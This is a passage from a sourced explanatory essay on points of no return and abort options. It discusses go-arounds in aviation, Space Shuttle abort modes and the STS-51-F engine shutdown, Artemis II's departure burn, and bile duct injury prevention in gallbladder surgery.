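Crews go around from only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report on go-around decisions. De Vries cites the same figure.

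This is the opposite of the error that stands out in the takeoff record, where crews often stopped when they should have continued. But the takeoff percentages come only from accidents and serious incidents, while the 3 per cent covers unstable approaches in general, most of which end in an uneventful landing. Crews seldom follow the go-around policy, but this does not mean that the other 97 per cent were all wrong to continue, since some approaches miss the criteria only slightly and a go-around carries risks of its own.

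A preference for being on the ground could explain why pilots stop during a takeoff and continue during an approach. But an approach also continues unless somebody acts to end it, and each safe landing after an unstable approach gives a crew less reason to go around next time. The figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The crews at Owatonna and Miami both tried to get airborne when they were running out of runway, which does not fit a simple preference for the ground.

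Disagreement between the pilots can also prevent a go-around. WTVR's *NTSB* (2025) reports that an Embraer 145 of the regional airline CommuteAir ran off a wet runway at Roanoke, Virginia, on 24 September 2025. According to ABC17NEWS, the first officer called for a go-around after the aircraft crossed the runway markings and again about halfway down the runway, but the captain continued both times. In 2010 the FAA had asked airlines to adopt policies that let either pilot call for a go-around and require the crew to respond at once.

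That policy is sound during an approach, when going around is nearly always possible and arguing about it uses up time, but it needs an end point. At Roanoke, an immediate response to the first call would probably have prevented the overrun. At Miami, the crew did respond to a call, but only about five seconds before the aircraft left the pavement. With a committed-to-stop point, both pilots would know when a call no longer requires them to go around.

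At Roanoke, a bed of crushable material beyond the runway stopped the aircraft, and none of the 53 people on board were hurt. More than 120 US airports have such beds, but Miami does not, according to Michigan Public's *Cargo jet tried to abort unsteady landing before Miami crash* (2026). The FAA's standard design is meant to stop aircraft entering at up to 70 knots, so a bed at Miami would probably have slowed the 767 considerably without stopping it.

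## Abort modes in crewed spaceflight

The Space Shuttle took about eight and a half minutes to reach orbit, and its crew had four main abort modes, each available for only part of the climb. Before every launch, NASA calculated when each mode would start and stop being available, and flight controllers in Houston radioed the crew as the Shuttle passed the important boundaries.

The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, a large external tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters burned out and fell away after about two minutes. The orbiter's three main engines, which drew liquid propellant from the tank, ran for another six and a half minutes. The crew then dropped the tank and used two smaller manoeuvring engines to finish the climb.

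Controllers could also call off a Shuttle launch after the main engines had started. According to NASA's *Ascent/Aborts Flight Procedures Handbook* (2005), these engines started 6.6 seconds before lift-off, and the computers lit the boosters only if all three had reached at least 90 per cent thrust. Solid boosters cannot be put out once lit, so NASA tested the liquid-fuel engines, which a computer can shut down, in the last seconds before the launch became irreversible. In June 1984 a faulty engine stopped Discovery's launch at this stage, the first time this had happened to a Shuttle. According to NASA's history of the flight, workers replaced the engine and Discovery flew on 30 August.

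### Four ways to survive an engine failure

NASA required that the orbiter be able to land on a runway after losing any one main engine at any point in the climb. No single abort mode could meet that requirement. The times below are typical, but actual times varied with the Shuttle's weight and target orbit.

| Abort mode | Engine failures it covered | What the Shuttle did | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
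| Return to launch site | From lift-off to about 4 minutes | Turned round under power and glided back | Florida, about 22 minutes after lift-off |
| Transoceanic landing | From about 2½ minutes until almost in orbit | Crossed the Atlantic below orbital speed | Spain or France, about 35 minutes after lift-off |
| Abort once around | From about 4½ minutes | Flew almost one circuit of the Earth | United States |
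| Abort to orbit | From about 4½ minutes | Continued to a lower orbit than planned | The same day, or after a full mission |

Returning to the launch site was the hardest of the four abort modes to fly. If an engine failed in the first two minutes, the crew had to wait for the boosters to burn out and separate, then for the vehicle to settle, before selecting the abort at 2 minutes 30 seconds. The Shuttle then kept flying away from Florida to burn off propellant. At a time calculated by the computer, the orbiter and its tank turned to face back the way they had come. The engines first cancelled the outward speed, then built up enough speed to return to the launch site.

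In the handbook's example, an engine fails just after lift-off, the Shuttle turns round at 7 minutes 42 seconds and the remaining engines stop at 12 minutes 38 seconds. The computer timed the turn so that the tank would be nearly empty when the engines stopped, because the orbiter might not have separated safely from a tank with more than about 2 per cent of its propellant left.

No crew ever had to attempt this abort. John Young, who commanded the first Shuttle flight, wrote in 1980 that it would take "continuous miracles interspersed by Acts of God". Hale (2008), a former manager of the Shuttle programme, quotes the remark in *Black Zones*, a series of posts, and adds that the abort would probably have failed on Young's own flight, because the predicted trajectory was wrong and the Shuttle flew higher than planned. The flight plan therefore showed the abort as available when it probably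 was not. Hale thought that NASA had since fixed the problems and that the manoeuvre would most likely work.

A transoceanic landing was closer to a normal flight. The crew selected it with a rotary switch and a button, and the computer steered towards the chosen runway while burning off manoeuvring-engine propellant. The main engines shut down before the orbiter reached orbital speed. The orbiter then dropped the external tank and descended much as it would at the end of a mission.

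For an abort once around, the orbiter needed enough speed to travel most of the way around the Earth. The crew could select this mode only after the main engines had stopped. For an abort to orbit, the crew aimed for a temporary orbit about 105 nautical miles up, where they could stay for at least a day while controllers planned the next step.

NASA designed the first manoeuvring burn after an early engine shutdown to suit both abort modes, so the crew could still choose afterwards between returning to Earth on the first orbit and staying in orbit. Controllers could use the minutes before the second burn to find out how much propellant was left and what else had gone wrong.

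### The order of preference

For a loss of engine power, NASA preferred an abort to orbit, then a transoceanic landing, then a return to the launch site. NASA's *ATO/AOA/TAL Training Manual* (1995) explains that this order gave the orbiter and crew the best chance of returning safely. The lower-ranked options were a landing at a less suitable overseas site and a shallow version of the abort once around, which saved propellant but exposed the orbiter to heating for longer.

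The order changed if the engines were working but something else had failed. A leaking cabin or a loss of cooling made time the main concern, so returning to the launch site moved from third to first, followed by a transoceanic landing and then an abort once around.

Some faults had their own order of preferred abort modes. If two of the main electrical circuits failed, the crew could not close the doors in the orbiter's underside where the tank's pipes had been. Open doors were especially dangerous in a transoceanic landing because it involved severe heating, so the crew would return to Florida if they still could and otherwise continue into orbit.

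NASA also planned for a second engine failure. From 2002, on flights to the most northerly orbits, crews that lost one engine would delay the turn towards Europe. This kept the Shuttle nearer the east coast of North America for longer, in case another engine failed before it could cross the ocean on the last one. An east coast landing was a poor abort mode compared with a transoceanic one, so crews would make the turn while a transoceanic landing on two engines was still very likely to succeed.

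### "Negative return" and "press to ATO"

The call "negative return", which normally came about four minutes into the flight, meant that the Shuttle was moving away from Florida too fast to get back. NASA's calculation allowed 15 seconds for deciding to abort, plus margins for weak engines and errors during the return. The call therefore already included part of the lead time that pilots approaching V1 have to subtract on their own.

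The call "press to ATO" (abort to orbit) meant that if one engine failed from then on, the Shuttle crew could continue and at least complete an abort once around, while dropping the tank in a safe area. They would have to burn off manoeuvring propellant to lighten the Shuttle. A later call, "press to MECO" (main engine cutoff, the planned end of the powered climb), meant that they could continue without burning off this propellant.

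During a Shuttle launch, the last chance to return to Florida ("negative return") came before the first point at which the Shuttle could reach a safe orbit after losing an engine ("press to ATO"). In an example in the 1995 manual, negative return came at 8,200 feet per second and press to ATO at about 9,100. Hale's rounded times, four minutes and four and a half, put them about 30 seconds apart. A Shuttle that lost an engine in that interval could neither go back nor reach a safe orbit, like a driver at a short yellow light who can neither stop in time nor clear the intersection. Partly to cover this gap, NASA needed staffed runways with acceptable weather in Europe or Africa for a transoceanic landing.

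Other calls described what the crew could do after losing two engines. "Single-engine TAL" meant that they could reach the main landing site across the Atlantic on the remaining engine. "Single-engine press" meant that one engine could take them at least once around the Earth, but it did not guarantee where the tank would fall.

If the radio failed, the crew used a cue card headed "No Comm Mode Boundaries". It listed the speeds at which each abort mode became available or unavailable, and the crew compared these with the speed on their instruments. Marks on the trajectory display showed roughly where the crew could no longer return to Florida and where they could first reach orbit.

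Speed was a better guide than elapsed time, because a Shuttle that accelerated slowly would also reach the boundary late. But the card assumed a normal flight before the failure. If an engine was stuck at low thrust, the Shuttle could use propellant and lose height in ways that the printed speeds did not reflect. Mission control had a program, the Abort Region Determinator, that recalculated the boundaries every second from the Shuttle's actual performance, but the crew had no equivalent on board.

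Controllers could also remotely light the abort button in the cockpit. If the voice link failed, the crew would know from the light that they should abort, but not which mode to select.

### Parts of the climb with no way out

The four modes applied when one engine failed. If two or three engines failed, the crew might have only a contingency abort, which NASA designed to save their lives, expecting to lose the orbiter. According to the 1995 manual, it would usually end with the crew bailing out.

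To bail out, the crew needed the orbiter in a steady glide below about 30,000 feet. They would then blow off the side hatch and parachute out, probably over the North Atlantic, and the empty orbiter would hit the sea. NASA added this option after the Challenger accident in 1986. Hale writes that every study had found a landing away from a runway unsurvivable, so the crew could not stay aboard and ditch.

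The orbiter also had to survive long enough to reach that glide. If the engines stopped when it was high but still too slow for orbit, it would fall steeply into thick air and have to pull out of the dive. United Space Alliance's *Contingency Aborts 21007/31007* (2007), a course handbook for astronauts, puts the limits at about 4.2 g and 470 knots of equivalent airspeed, a measure of the air's force on the vehicle. Beyond these limits, the orbiter would probably break up or go out of control. NASA called the parts of the climb where this could happen "black zones".

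A crew could generally survive two engine failures, at least long enough to bail out, although according to the handbook survival was uncertain in a few cases during a return to Florida. Three failures created several black zones. One lay between 8,000 and 13,000 feet per second, which includes the speeds from negative return to press to ATO on the example card. The guidance program did not account for these zones and would fly the manoeuvre best suited to the Shuttle's position even if nobody expected it to work.

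Much of this was based on simulations, and some on what the handbook calls engineering judgement. No crew flew a contingency abort, so the boundaries of the zones were estimates.

The other large black zone covered most or all of the first two minutes. If all three main engines stopped while the boosters were burning, the boosters would keep pushing, and the joints holding the vehicle together could fail. There was no abort mode for a booster failure, because the crew could not shut a booster down or safely separate from it while it was thrusting.

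Challenger was in this period when it broke up on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after lift-off. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the boosters' steering had responded correctly to every command and to gusts of wind. The crew had no recognisable sign of the leak, and an earlier warning would not have helped because there was nothing they could do. People could have prevented the accident only before the boosters lit, as with the engine mount at Louisville.

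The first four Shuttle flights carried ejection seats. In principle, the crew could use them from about 10 seconds after lift-off, when the Shuttle was high enough for a parachute to open, until about 90 seconds. Controllers then called "negative seats", because above 80,000 feet air friction would have melted the plastic of the helmets. The seats probably never provided a workable abort mode, because, as Hale points out, astronauts who ejected even within those 80 seconds would have passed through the boosters' exhaust.

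A capsule on top of a rocket can have a small escape rocket that pulls it clear. An escape rocket saved the two cosmonauts of a Soyuz whose launcher exploded on the pad in 1983. NASA studied many escape systems for the Shuttle, but according to Hale the good ones were so heavy that they left no capacity for cargo.

Engineers can also shrink some black zones by planning a lower flight path, which makes the fall after an engine failure less steep but reduces the payload the vehicle can carry. The first Shuttle flight after Challenger used such a path, and NASA then went back to the standard one. The length of the periods without an abort option was therefore partly NASA's choice, made so that the Shuttle could carry more to orbit.

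### STS-51-F, July 1985

Only one Shuttle main engine ever shut down early during ascent, and it was working normally. This happened on STS-51-F, a Challenger flight six months before the accident that destroyed the orbiter. The mission had already been aborted once, on 12 July 1985, when the computers shut down all three engines on the pad three seconds before lift-off because a coolant valve was slow to close. That abort delayed the launch by 17 days.

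Each engine had two temperature sensors at its high-pressure fuel pump. If the pump overheated, the engine might explode, so a computer shut the engine down when the readings passed a limit. The computer ignored sensors with impossible readings but could not detect wrong readings that were plausible.

The times in this table come mainly from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) and *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), a detailed account in the agency's staff newspaper.

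| Time after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | One sensor on the centre engine begins to drift |
| 3:31 or 3:41 | The engine's other sensor fails, and the computer ignores it |
| 5:43 | The drifting sensor passes the limit, and the computer stops the engine |
| 6:06 | The crew has selected abort to orbit, and the Shuttle starts burning off propellant |
| 7:00 | The Shuttle can now reach Europe on one engine |
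| 8:00–8:10 | It passes the last point where it could lose a second engine and still drop the tank safely |
| 8:13 | A sensor on the right engine passes the limit |
| 9:42 | The two remaining engines stop as planned |

When the centre engine stopped, Challenger was too far out to return to Florida, but it could reach orbit on two engines. The flight dynamics officer, Brian Perry, told the flight director that the right mode was abort to orbit, and the flight director had the astronaut at the radio tell the crew. Gordon Fullerton, the commander, turned the abort switch and pressed the button. The shuttle began burning off propellant about 25 seconds after the shutdown. The team had practised a very similar failure three days before.

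A shutdown too early for an abort to orbit would have forced a transoceanic landing at Zaragoza in Spain. According to the newspaper, Challenger was in a 45-second period when it could reach orbit only by burning off propellant, and Perry recalled being fairly close to the end of it. If he was right, the engine could probably have stopped some tens of seconds earlier and still allowed an abort to orbit, although the newspaper suggests that a few seconds might have made the difference. A shutdown two minutes earlier, when the first of the engine's sensors failed, would have been too early.

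After the first shutdown, the system automatically switched off the temperature limits on the other two engines so that another bad sensor could not shut down a second engine. At seven minutes, Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had the limits switched back on. Challenger could now land in Spain with a single engine, and she did not want to leave an engine unprotected without a strong reason.

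A little over a minute later, Challenger had flown too far to drop its tank safely if another engine stopped, and a sensor on the right engine was malfunctioning. So Howard called "limits to inhibit", and Fullerton switched off the automatic engine shutdown again.

People often credit that call with saving the Shuttle. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, thought Howard and Perry both deserved medals, but said it was very hard to know whether the engine would really have shut down. According to the mission report, the engine's other sensor stayed within its limits throughout.

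It is also uncertain what would have happened if the engine had stopped. *Abort to Orbit* (Crawford, 1985) reposted parts of an Aviation Week article in which the flight director said that Challenger could still have reached a "safe but tenuous orbit". However, the 39-ton tank would have come down in Europe, somewhere along a line through central France, Switzerland and Italy towards Athens, so a second false alarm may have most clearly endangered people on the ground.

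Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, raised it with three extra burns and landed on 6 August after a mission one day longer than scheduled.

### When an alarm should lose its power to stop

The shutdown at 5:43 was a mistake, since the engine could have kept running. An automatic limit is still reasonable, because a computer can stop an overheating engine before it explodes, while a person may be too slow. But how useful the limit was changed during the climb, because the consequences of losing an engine changed.

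Suppose that p is the probability that a reading above the limit comes from a real fault. With the protection on, the engine stops whether the fault is real or not, at a cost S. With it off, the engine explodes if the fault is real, at a cost X. Leaving the protection off is better when:

p × X < S

Suppose an explosion counts as 100 units of harm. If losing the engine counts as 5, the computer should stop the engine whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5 per cent. If losing the engine counts as 60, the computer should stop it only when that chance is above 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same reading can justify a shutdown at seven minutes and not at eight and a half. The calculation leaves out the chance that a controller would notice a real fault in time, which would strengthen the case for switching the protection off.

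Howard also had better evidence than the computer, which relied on the two temperature sensors alone. An overheating pump would have needed more power, and a valve feeding it would have opened further. Data from the centre engine showed no such change, and the pressures were normal.

Having two sensors gave less protection than it seemed to, because both were of a design that had failed on earlier flights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, the wire inside weakened at 1,970 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at which workers had melted metal to join the sensor's parts. Two sensors with the same weakness can give the same false reading, and three of Challenger's six failed on that flight. NASA had an improved version ready for the next mission.

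The computer took one reading a second and needed three in a row above the limit to stop the engine. Howard's call had to pass through the flight director and the radio operator to reach Fullerton. Aviation Week put the radio message at 8:45, about half a minute after the sensor first malfunctioned. If that time is right, rapidly rising false readings on both sensors would have stopped the engine before the call reached Fullerton.

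It would have been safer for controllers to turn the protection off as Challenger passed the last point for losing another engine, without waiting for a symptom. They would then have had to accept a small risk of a real explosion with no automatic defence. Aircraft designers make a similar trade when they suppress minor warnings, but not warnings of engine failure, during the fast part of a takeoff.

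### Leaving for the Moon

For a crew going to the Moon, translunar injection, the burn that sends them out of Earth orbit, is another commitment. They can get home within hours before the burn, but the return takes days after it.

Mission planners can choose a free-return path, on which the spacecraft passes behind the Moon and lunar gravity bends its course back towards the Earth. The crew can then get home without another large burn, though the spacecraft may still need small course corrections. Planners have historically kept this path for emergencies, according to Astronomy's *NASA Artemis 2 astronauts leave Earth for the Moon*.

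In the best-known case, Apollo 13, an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970, about 56 hours into the flight, when the spacecraft was most of the way to the Moon. The crew had left their free-return path about a day earlier to reach their landing site. Controllers could have tried to turn them straight round to get them home sooner, but this required the main engine, which was in the damaged part of the spacecraft. The crew would also have had to discard the lunar lander, which now supplied their air and power.

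The Apollo 13 crew went around the Moon instead of turning straight back to Earth. About five and a half hours after the explosion, they used the lander's engine to get back onto a free-return path, and they fired it again after passing the Moon to shorten the journey. All three men survived. The slower abort mode was better because it needed only a small burn from an engine that still worked.

On Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, NASA used free return as the planned route. The plan also had the crew, the first to fly in an Orion spacecraft, spend about a day in high Earth orbit checking it before leaving for the Moon.

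Artemis II lifted off at 6:35 p.m. Eastern time on 1 April. The rocket's upper stage then raised the highest point of the orbit while the crew set up the cabin and tested equipment, including the toilet (NASA, 2026). That high point was more than 40,000 miles from the Earth (CBS News, 2026), and one circuit of an orbit that long takes most of a day. The crew therefore had time for the checks before Orion returned to its low point, the most efficient place for the departure burn.

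The next morning Orion fired its main engine for 43 seconds to adjust the orbit (NASA, 2026). This also tested the engine, which had to perform the departure burn. Mission managers then polled "go" (Dicht, *Artemis II Mission Day 2 Recap*), and the engine lit at 7:49 p.m. on 2 April, about 25 hours after lift-off.

Orion's departure burn lasted 5 minutes 50 seconds and added 1,274 feet per second, whereas a spacecraft leaving from a low circular orbit would need about 10,000. The upper stage had supplied most of the speed before the checks began, but Orion was still in orbit around the Earth, and a short burn could have brought it down. NASA delayed only the last part of the acceleration, which committed Orion to leaving orbit, until after the checks.

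NASA's *Artemis II Translunar Injection Burn* (2026) describes the burn as both sending the crew around the Moon and returning them to Earth. SpacePolicyOnline's *Four Astronauts Headed to Moon After Successful TLI Burn* calls it the deorbit burn for the same reason. The burn was accurate enough that controllers cancelled the first planned correction, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 3* (2026).

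California Insider's *Moon-Bound Artemis II Leaving Earth Orbit on Historic Mission* reports that, according to NASA officials, the crew could feasibly turn back only in the first one to two days after the burn that sent them towards the Moon. After that, the quickest way home was round the Moon, with splashdown due on 10 April, eight days after departure.

A free-return trajectory protects a crew well against engine failure but does little if their air supply is failing, because they need air for the whole trip home. This is the strongest argument for the day in Earth orbit. The checks covered equipment that the crew could not do without for a week, at a point when a serious fault would have ended the trip to the Moon but probably not killed them.

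A checkout finds only the faults that appear while it lasts. Apollo 13's oxygen tank had damaged wiring before launch, and the crew ran the fans inside it several times without an explosion. The tank failed more than twice as long after launch as Artemis II's departure burn, so after a similar day of checks in Earth orbit, managers would probably have approved Apollo 13's departure.

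## Commitment points in surgery

A surgeon can leave irreversible cuts until late in an operation and check just before making them, much as the Artemis II crew tested their spacecraft before the burn that committed them to the Moon. But no clock or speed display shows when it is safe to cut. The surgeon has to judge that from the visible tissue, which in keyhole surgery appears on a camera feed.

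### Two ducts that look alike

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. A side branch, the cystic duct, leads to the gallbladder. Below that branch, the main duct continues to the intestine as the common bile duct. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon places metal clips on and then cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood.

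During gallbladder removal, the surgeon can still stop and leave the gallbladder in place before clipping the cystic duct and cystic artery. Cutting them takes away the gallbladder's outlet and main blood supply, so it then has to come out. Because removal was already the plan, passing this point of no return does no harm if the surgeon has cut the right structures. The danger is mistakenly cutting the common bile duct, which carries all of the liver's bile.

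A specialist can often repair a severed duct by joining what remains of it to a loop of intestine. This compensates for the injury but doesn't reverse it, because bile flows again but the patient's anatomy has permanently changed and the duct may later narrow or become infected. *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, 2020), from five surgical societies, describes a series in which specialists succeeded in 90.5 per cent of 137 first repairs. Among 163 patients whose original surgeon had attempted the repair, 20.9 per cent of those attempts succeeded. The gap is exaggerated, since patients whose first repair worked had little reason to see a specialist, but the guideline still strongly recommends referral.

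*Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025) puts the rate of bile duct injury at about 3 in 1,000 operations. With 750,000 to 1 million operations a year in the United States, that is roughly 2,250 to 3,000 injuries annually. The large studies that Brunt and colleagues reviewed found major injuries in 1.5 to 3.6 of every 1,000 operations, compared with 1 or 2 per 1,000 when surgeons routinely operated through a large incision.

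Better equipment has not yet solved the problem. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) found bile duct injuries in 0.23 per cent of ordinary keyhole gallbladder removals and 0.72 per cent of robotic ones among US Medicare patients. A surgeon whom Peregrin interviewed suspected that his colleagues use the robot for the hardest gallbladders. But the robotic rate was also about three times as high among the patients at lowest risk, at 0.47 per cent against 0.15 per cent.

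### How surgeons come to cut the wrong duct

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 major injuries in patients they had assessed or treated afterwards. They had the notes and X-rays from the original operations, and unedited videos of 22 of them. They traced 97 per cent of the injuries to misperception and 3 per cent to poor technique.

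In the most common pattern, seen in 61 per cent of the cases, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, cut it deliberately and later removed part of it with the gallbladder. The lower end of the gallbladder was stuck to the common duct and hid the real cystic duct, so the common duct seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. As the surgeon cleared tissue from the common duct, it began to move with the gallbladder and looked even more like the cystic duct. The videos of these cases showed no extensive inflammation that would have warned the surgeon.

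In 188 of the 252 operations, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Some surgeons had taken an X-ray that showed it. For this X-ray, called a cholangiogram, the surgeon injects dye through a small cut in what should be the cystic duct. Surgeons took 60 cholangiograms as routine. The injury was visible on 43, and they interpreted 9 of those correctly. In two of the nine cases, the surgeon had cut the common duct before the film was ready. Surgeons who took the X-ray because they suspected an injury found it in 17 of 18 cases.

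Those injuries may have been more obvious, but the difference is large. Way and colleagues explain it by confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement one has already made. This is a problem for any rule that surgeons should check when in doubt. Brunt and colleagues strongly recommend imaging when the anatomy is uncertain, but most of the surgeons in Way's series don't seem to have been uncertain.

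The 97 per cent depends partly on definitions. Way and colleagues counted a deliberate cut through the wrong duct as misperception, and blamed judgement only if the surgeon had departed from orthodox technique or should not have attempted keyhole surgery. They might therefore have attributed a cut made too early to misperception if many other surgeons were doing the same at the time. The series also contains no uninjured patients, so it cannot show how often surgeons face the same illusion and recognise it.

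In about 72 per cent of the injury cases, the surgeon cut a duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct. Most of the other injuries happened during dissection, when the surgeon was working too close to a duct hidden by tissue or blood. A check just before cutting could have prevented many of the mistaken cuts, but it comes too late to prevent the dissection injuries.

### The critical view of safety

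Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced the critical view of safety in 1995. It consists of three conditions that the surgeon confirms before clipping or cutting anything:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the edge of the liver.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver, which exposes the cystic plate, the surface it was attached to.
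- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The common bile duct passes by the gallbladder and appears to enter it only if tissue hides the gap between them. Once the surgeon has cleared the triangle and lifted the lower gallbladder away from the liver, it is much harder to mistake a duct that passes by for one that ends there. With the older "infundibular" method, the surgeon looks for the place where the gallbladder narrows into what appears to be its duct, but in Way's most common pattern that appearance was false.

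Brunt and colleagues also suggest that the surgeon pause briefly to confirm the conditions before clipping or cutting. Brunt told Peregrin that surgeons should do this in any operation "before you burn your bridges". The guideline panel found no evidence on whether the pause prevents injuries, but recommended it based on experience and because it takes almost no time.

### How often surgeons obtain the view

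The answer depends on who judges it:

| Operations | Number | Who judged the view | View obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year audit, to 2018 | 1,226 | Surgeons, in their notes | 92.0% |
| India, 2024–2026 | 41 | The surgeon, after consulting a colleague | 85.4% |
| Indonesia, 2023 | 107 | Researchers, from medical records | 82.2% |
| Israel, 2022–2023 | 279 | Three experts watching videos | 74.2% |
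| Italy, 2017–2019 | 604 | Surgeons, with an outside reviewer | 73.7% |
| Jordan, 2023 | 150 | Surgeons, in their notes | 68.7% |

The audit is *Ten-year Audit of Safe Bail-Out Alternatives to the Critical View of Safety*, by Manatakis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2019). The Indian figure comes from *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)*, by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), and the Indonesian figure from *Anticipating critical view of safety challenges in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2025). Other hospitals achieve the critical view much less often. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety*, a study from Yemen, reports a rate of 32 per cent and cites earlier results between 18 and 52 per cent.

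Surgeons' own notes overstate how often they obtain the critical view of safety. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared the notes for the Israeli videos with the majority opinion of the three experts. The notes recorded the view in 92.5 per cent of the operations, 18 percentage points more than the experts did. In *Critical View of Safety*, a photographic study of 309 operations, surgeons believed they had obtained the view in 99 per cent of cases, but the professors who reviewed the photographs agreed in 80 per cent. The 92 per cent in the ten-year audit may therefore be too high as well.

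Teaching can help surgeons obtain a satisfactory view more often. *Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons’ Ability* reports one in 8 of 20 operations before a course for young surgeons and in 19 of 20 after it. The study was far too small to show an effect on injuries.

### Does the view prevent injuries?

Nobody has run a randomised trial comparing the view with another way of identifying the duct, because injuries are so rare. Brunt and colleagues estimate that a trial would need 9,000 patients to detect a fall in the injury rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, the standard formula gives nearly 16,000 patients. For a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, it gives about 78,000.

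The support is therefore mostly observational. For the guideline, Brunt and colleagues pooled four studies of surgeons who used the critical view, covering 5,446 operations, and found 2 injuries per million. Three studies of the older infundibular method, covering 10,060 operations, gave 1.5 per 1,000. The first figure is far too precise for its data, because a single injury in 5,446 operations would be 184 per million. Even with no injuries, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,800. That is still lower than the infundibular rate, but the patients and hospitals differed. The panel considered the comparison highly prone to bias and based its recommendation on expert opinion.

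Manatakis and colleagues saw no major duct injury in their 1,226 operations. By the same reasoning, the true injury rate could be as high as 1 in 400, which is close to the rate surgeons are trying to reduce.

The Italian study, *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Sgaramella, Gurrado and colleagues, 2020), followed patients in 30 surgical departments. Duct injury or bleeding occurred in 5 of the 445 operations in which the surgeon obtained the critical view (1.1 per cent) and 6 of the 159 in which the surgeon did not (3.8 per cent). After adjustment for other illnesses, the odds of these complications were 72 per cent lower with the view. This result would no longer be statistically significant if one of the 11 affected patients had been in the other group. The researchers also excluded 35 operations in which the surgeon changed to open surgery, including 5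 in which the reason for the change was a bile duct injury. The analysis contains only 5 patients with duct injuries, so it may have left out half of them.

Other researchers started from the injuries. Brunt and colleagues cite an analysis of 528 patients treated in Amsterdam, in which only 6.3 per cent of operation reports documented the view. They also describe a review of 65 videos, in which the view appeared in none of the 11 operations with a bile duct injury and in 72 per cent of those without complications. If the view were unrelated to injury, the chance of its being absent from all 11 would be less than one in a million.

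Difficult gallbladders must explain part of the connection between obtaining the view and avoiding injury, since inflammation makes the view harder to obtain and an injury more likely. They probably don't explain all of it, because Way's videos of the most common injury showed no extensive inflammation and 57 of the 252 operation reports mentioned nothing unusual. The explanation matters less for deciding when to stop. Even if failure to obtain the view only indicates a dangerous gallbladder, the surgeon still has good reason not to cut.

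Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, raised the harder objection that the many proposed prevention methods had made little visible difference to published injury rates. Supporters can reply that surgeons obtain the view less often than they record it, and the video studies support this. But if supporters take every injury as proof that the view was incomplete, no result could count against the method. To test it, independent reviewers would have to judge the view without knowing the patient's outcome.

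The view is also not a complete safeguard. One of Sgaramella's patients had a minor bile leak even though the surgeon had obtained the view. In one of Kumar's operations, an unusual bile duct drained into the gallbladder near its neck. The surgeon had obtained the view but removed only part of the gallbladder to preserve that duct.

### Ways out when the view fails

A surgeon who cannot obtain the view still has several abort modes. Brunt and colleagues prefer partial removal, in which the surgeon takes out the stones and most of the gallbladder but leaves the part nearest the ducts. This avoids dissecting in the hepatocystic triangle. The surgeon may close the remnant or leave it open. The surgeon can also put a drainage tube into the gallbladder and end the operation, but many patients then have further trouble unless a surgeon later removes the gallbladder. Manatakis and colleagues recorded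 52 partial removals and only one drainage tube.

Surgeons can also change to open surgery, which lets them feel the tissue. Way and colleagues think the loss of touch is the main reason misidentification is more common in keyhole surgery. But a larger incision does not remove the inflammation or reveal which duct is which, so the surgeon still has to identify the duct or choose partial removal. In Way's series, surgeons changed to open surgery in 33 patients because they could not see well enough, and discovered the bile duct injury in only 6 of them. The guideline panel reviewed 13 studies of changing to open surgery, found none that answered its question and made no recommendation.

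*Risk factors and outcomes of bailout procedures during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Ceresoli, Graziano and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,805 patients with acute gallbladder inflammation at 22 hospitals in northern Italy. Surgeons switched to a bailout procedure in 176 operations, or 9.8 per cent. Of these, 85 were full removals through an open incision, 68 were keyhole partial removals and 23 were open partial removals. In just over half of the cases with a recorded reason, the surgeon could not obtain the critical view of safety.

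Patients who had a bailout procedure did worse than the others. Bile leaked in 10.8 per cent of them, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others, and 3.4 per cent had a bile duct injury, compared with 0.3 per cent. These figures don't show that the bailouts caused the harm, because the patients who had them were older and sicker, and nearly three times as many had an abscess in the gallbladder wall. In two cases, an injury or leak was the reason for the bailout. A bad result after a bailout, as after a rejected takeoff, doesn't prove that stopping was the wrong decision.

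Hospitals differed widely in how readily their surgeons used a bailout option. For similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals, the odds of a bailout were typically 2.4 times higher at one than at the other. Some surgeons are probably bailing out unnecessarily, or others are continuing when they should stop, but the study cannot show which.

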